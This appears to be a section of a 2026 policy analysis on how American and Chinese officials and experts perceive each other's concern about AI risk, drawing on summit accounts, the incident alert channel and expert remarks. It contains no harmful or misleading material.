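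Other people in China have the opposite impression of America. Several experts told Olcott and colleagues that the American debate centers on existential risks and keeping AI under control, while Chinese regulators concentrate on present problems such as cyberattacks and politically sensitive content. Anyone who judges America by its most prominent debate could easily overestimate how much Americans fear AI, since most practitioners in the IST survey thought human extinction from AI very unlikely.

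American concern about AI risk can also change faster than foreign analysts update their view of it. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, an expert said the Trump administration had begun to take AI risk more seriously over the previous month, after Anthropic briefed it on its Mythos model's capabilities. A Chinese adviser's accurate assessment of the administration in March might therefore have been out of date by May.

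According to a journalist's summary in Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators think the Trump administration sought the September discussions because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. This is almost the reverse of Bessent's explanation in May. Both accounts attribute the other side's interest in guardrails to a fear of losing, and neither depends on the other side being afraid of AI.

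### Reactions to Amodei's essay

Amodei's essay gave Chinese experts and officials a chance to say how they understood an American who claims to be frightened of AI. Xiao told Olcott and colleagues that she was worried and disappointed. She said China's AI safety experts wanted to work with the United States on advanced risks, but the essay suggested there was less room for cooperation than they had expected. She also objected that tying the subject to national security made cooperation harder. She was commenting on the terms Amodei proposed, and nothing in her reported remarks suggests she thinks his fear is insincere.

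Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the official reply on September 14, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance of AI. Guo could have meant that Americans exaggerate the danger of AI or of China. The second reading is more likely, because Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, and Xi had called for measures against loss of control two months earlier. A coder who marked Guo's statement as "says the rival is pretending" would be treating a complaint about hostility to China as a claim about American beliefs.

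The Global Times went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, ABC News reports. An unnamed Chinese expert told the newspaper that Amodei's motives were mainly commercial, according to Olcott and colleagues. Of all the reactions, this comes closest to calling the fear a pretense, but it doesn't actually do so, since the head of an AI company can be terrified of the technology and also want rules that hurt his competitors. The remark is also about one executive, so it doesn't show what the expert thinks American officials believe.

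Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Xiao's center, separated rivalry from shared danger more clearly. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun described competition over chips and models as one strand of the relationship and common risks, which included losing control of AI agents, as the other. Sun also complained to Olcott and colleagues about American claims that Chinese models owe their progress to distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs. Sun thinks these claims create political pressure that obstructs cooperation. An expert can therefore resent American accusations and still believe that losing control of AI endangers both countries.

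### The unofficial talks and the government dialogue

Chinese think tanks and technology companies held unofficial talks with American counterparts in the weeks before the September summit. Participants told Olcott and colleagues that they shared a fear of losing control of AI, but that the technological rivalry made it harder to agree on guardrails. Some employees of leading AI companies took part, although the companies had held no formal talks with each other about the risks.

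Xiao similarly wrote in May, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), that she had "personally observed" that many experts on both sides shared similar concerns. She was referring to dialogues that covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and other subjects.

These two accounts are the best indirect evidence of what each side believes about the other's views, because the speakers had listened to the other side before describing it. They suggest that the perception gap among regular participants is small, at least on whether the other delegation is worried at all. The accounts may overlap, however, since Xiao's institution took part in the talks that Olcott and colleagues describe. The reporters also don't state how many participants said this or which country they came from. Most officials in either government have never attended such a meeting.

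Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last such talks, under President Biden. In mid-September Olcott and colleagues reported that no formal talks had followed. An American commerce official had met China's Cyberspace Administration in July, on the sidelines of a ministerial meeting in Chengdu, but he used the occasion to raise the complaint about distillation.

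On September 20, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The United States kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes these as incidents that threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

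That setting makes the exchange harder to interpret, because officials who are also negotiating tariffs have a reason to look cooperative on everything else. Sheehan (2026) had warned in July against mixing AI safety talks with trade bargaining. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he argued that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for looser chip controls.

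Accounts of what the Washington summit achieved differ because they were written at different times. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit ended on September 25, reported that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count.

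Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two decisions but calls the technology "artificial intelligence." The White House had announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Survey designers should avoid "super intelligence" because Bessent uses it for AI in general, while a Chinese respondent might reasonably think it refers only to future systems far more capable than people.

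The third Trump-Xi meeting of the year took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. It doesn't mention the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described the next day. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI.

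Two days before the meeting, nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A search of news from late November onward found no report that the dialogue's November round had taken place.

Xiao argued in September that an incident channel is useful to two governments that each worry about having an accident mistaken for an attack, since an erroneous warning or an unintended cyber operation could look deliberate when trust is low and time is short. The agreement is therefore some evidence that each government expects the other to want warnings about AI failures. It is hardly evidence that either thinks the other fears a catastrophe, because the channel would be worth having even if nobody imagined a failure worse than a power cut.

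### Distrust, doubt and a low estimate of concern

Most of the unfavorable remarks are about the other side's motives. What the other side wants from the talks, whether it knows how to make AI safe, and whether it is worried are separate questions. An American could think, without contradiction, that most Chinese regulators are afraid of losing control of AI, can't detect a model that hides its abilities, and want talks mainly to get better chips.

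| Remark | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing wants to discuss guardrails because America leads (Bessent, May) | Official's statement | Distrust of motives |
| "Fear-mongering" hampers governance (Guo) | Official's statement | Distrust of motives |
| Amodei's motives are mainly commercial (unnamed Chinese expert) | Expert's remark in a state-run newspaper | Distrust of motives |
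| Amodei's essay leaves less room for cooperation (Xiao) | Expert's remark | Distrust of motives |
| Washington wants talks because it fears losing its lead (Chinese commentators) | Journalist's summary | Distrust of motives |
| The two countries "each see the other as the problem" (ABC News headline) | Journalist's summary | Distrust of motives |
| Some Chinese scientists' ideas about AI risk are poorly thought through (a commentator) | Expert's remark | Doubt about competence |
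| Long-term risks may lose out to containing China (Xin) | Expert's remark | A low estimate of priority |
| Chinese motivation to address catastrophe may be limited (Carnegie analysts) | Experts' remark | A low estimate of concern |
| Both governments increasingly see AI safety as strategic (Xiao) | Expert's remark | A fairly high estimate of concern |
| Both sides of the unofficial talks fear loss of control (participants) | Journalist's summary | A high estimate of concern among participants |

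Six of the nine unfavorable remarks are evidence only of distrust. The doubt about competence comes from *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a commentary whose author thinks the scientists' views haven't faced enough tough debate but accepts that many of the risks they point to are real. This criticism is evidence that Chinese scientists are worried, since they must have thought about the risks to have views on them.

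The difference matters because each belief needs a different remedy. Suppose an American adviser thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is seriously worried. She also thinks that a worried Beijing would keep a promise to slow down 90 percent of the time, and that an unworried one would never slow down. She therefore puts the chance of its slowing at 45 percent, below the two-thirds needed in the slowdown game. If a survey made her certain that Beijing is worried, her estimate would rise to 90 percent and she would advise the United States to slow down too.

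Her colleague already thinks Beijing is 80 percent likely to be worried, but he gives even a worried Beijing only a 60 percent chance of keeping its promise, so he puts the chance that it slows down at 48 percent. The same survey would raise his figure only to 60 percent, and he would still advise racing. The two advisers started with nearly the same forecast and gave the same advice, but he would need inspections, rather than better information about Chinese opinion, to change his mind.

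Sheehan draws a related distinction between trust and confidence. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously," he writes, Americans can't simply believe them. But Americans can often tell from conversation whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. This confidence in the other side's understanding doesn't require trust in its intentions, nor does it guarantee that the other side will act.

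Sheehan also predicts that if the two sides learn nothing about each other's testing and safeguards, leaders in both countries will assume that the other is sacrificing safety in a reckless race. That assumption is about the rival's conduct, and leaders who share it may disagree about how worried the rival is. A leader can think that a rival is reckless because it is unafraid, or that it is afraid but races anyway because it fears losing more. A leader who believed the second about China could be wrongly recorded as underestimating Chinese concern if nobody asked him about it directly.

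Some writers think the race is largely an American assumption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing that almost no one outside the West promotes the strong version of the race story, and that it doesn't match how China frames AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. If these writers are right, Americans overestimate China's determination to reach superintelligence first. Americans could make that error and still estimate Chinese fear of AI accurately, or even overestimate it, since a government might decline to race out of lack of interest rather than fear.

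### The likely direction of each gap

American officials may underestimate Chinese concern about AI risk. Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to its position in the AI race, and the foreign policy elites studied earlier relied on stereotypes even about their own public. But Bessent's public remarks may not reflect his private view. A low estimate would be wrong only if Chinese officials are worried, and nobody has measured whether they are.

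American experts who attend the unofficial talks could err in the other direction. They meet the Chinese experts who care most about catastrophe, while executives in Chinese companies report hardly any discussion of it. These Americans might be nearly right about the people they have met, but if a survey asked them about Chinese AI researchers in general, they might overestimate how many worry about catastrophe.

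The Chinese gap probably depends on which Americans the question is about. Someone who follows Trump's statements may underestimate concern among the officials who work for him, while someone who follows the debate among AI researchers may overestimate it. Xin's remark and the comments to Olcott and colleagues point in opposite directions, so the published evidence doesn't favor either underestimation or overestimation.

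None of this evidence is precise enough to calculate the gap between what one side thinks the other believes and what the other actually believes. Xiao's "many experts" could mean 30 percent or 70 percent. If 50 percent of American experts were actually worried, the first reading would be 20 points too low and the second 20 points too high. For American beliefs about Chinese views, both the American estimates and the Chinese benchmark are missing. For Chinese beliefs about American views, the IST survey provides a rough benchmark for one group of Americans, but no one has published a Chinese estimate of how that group answered.
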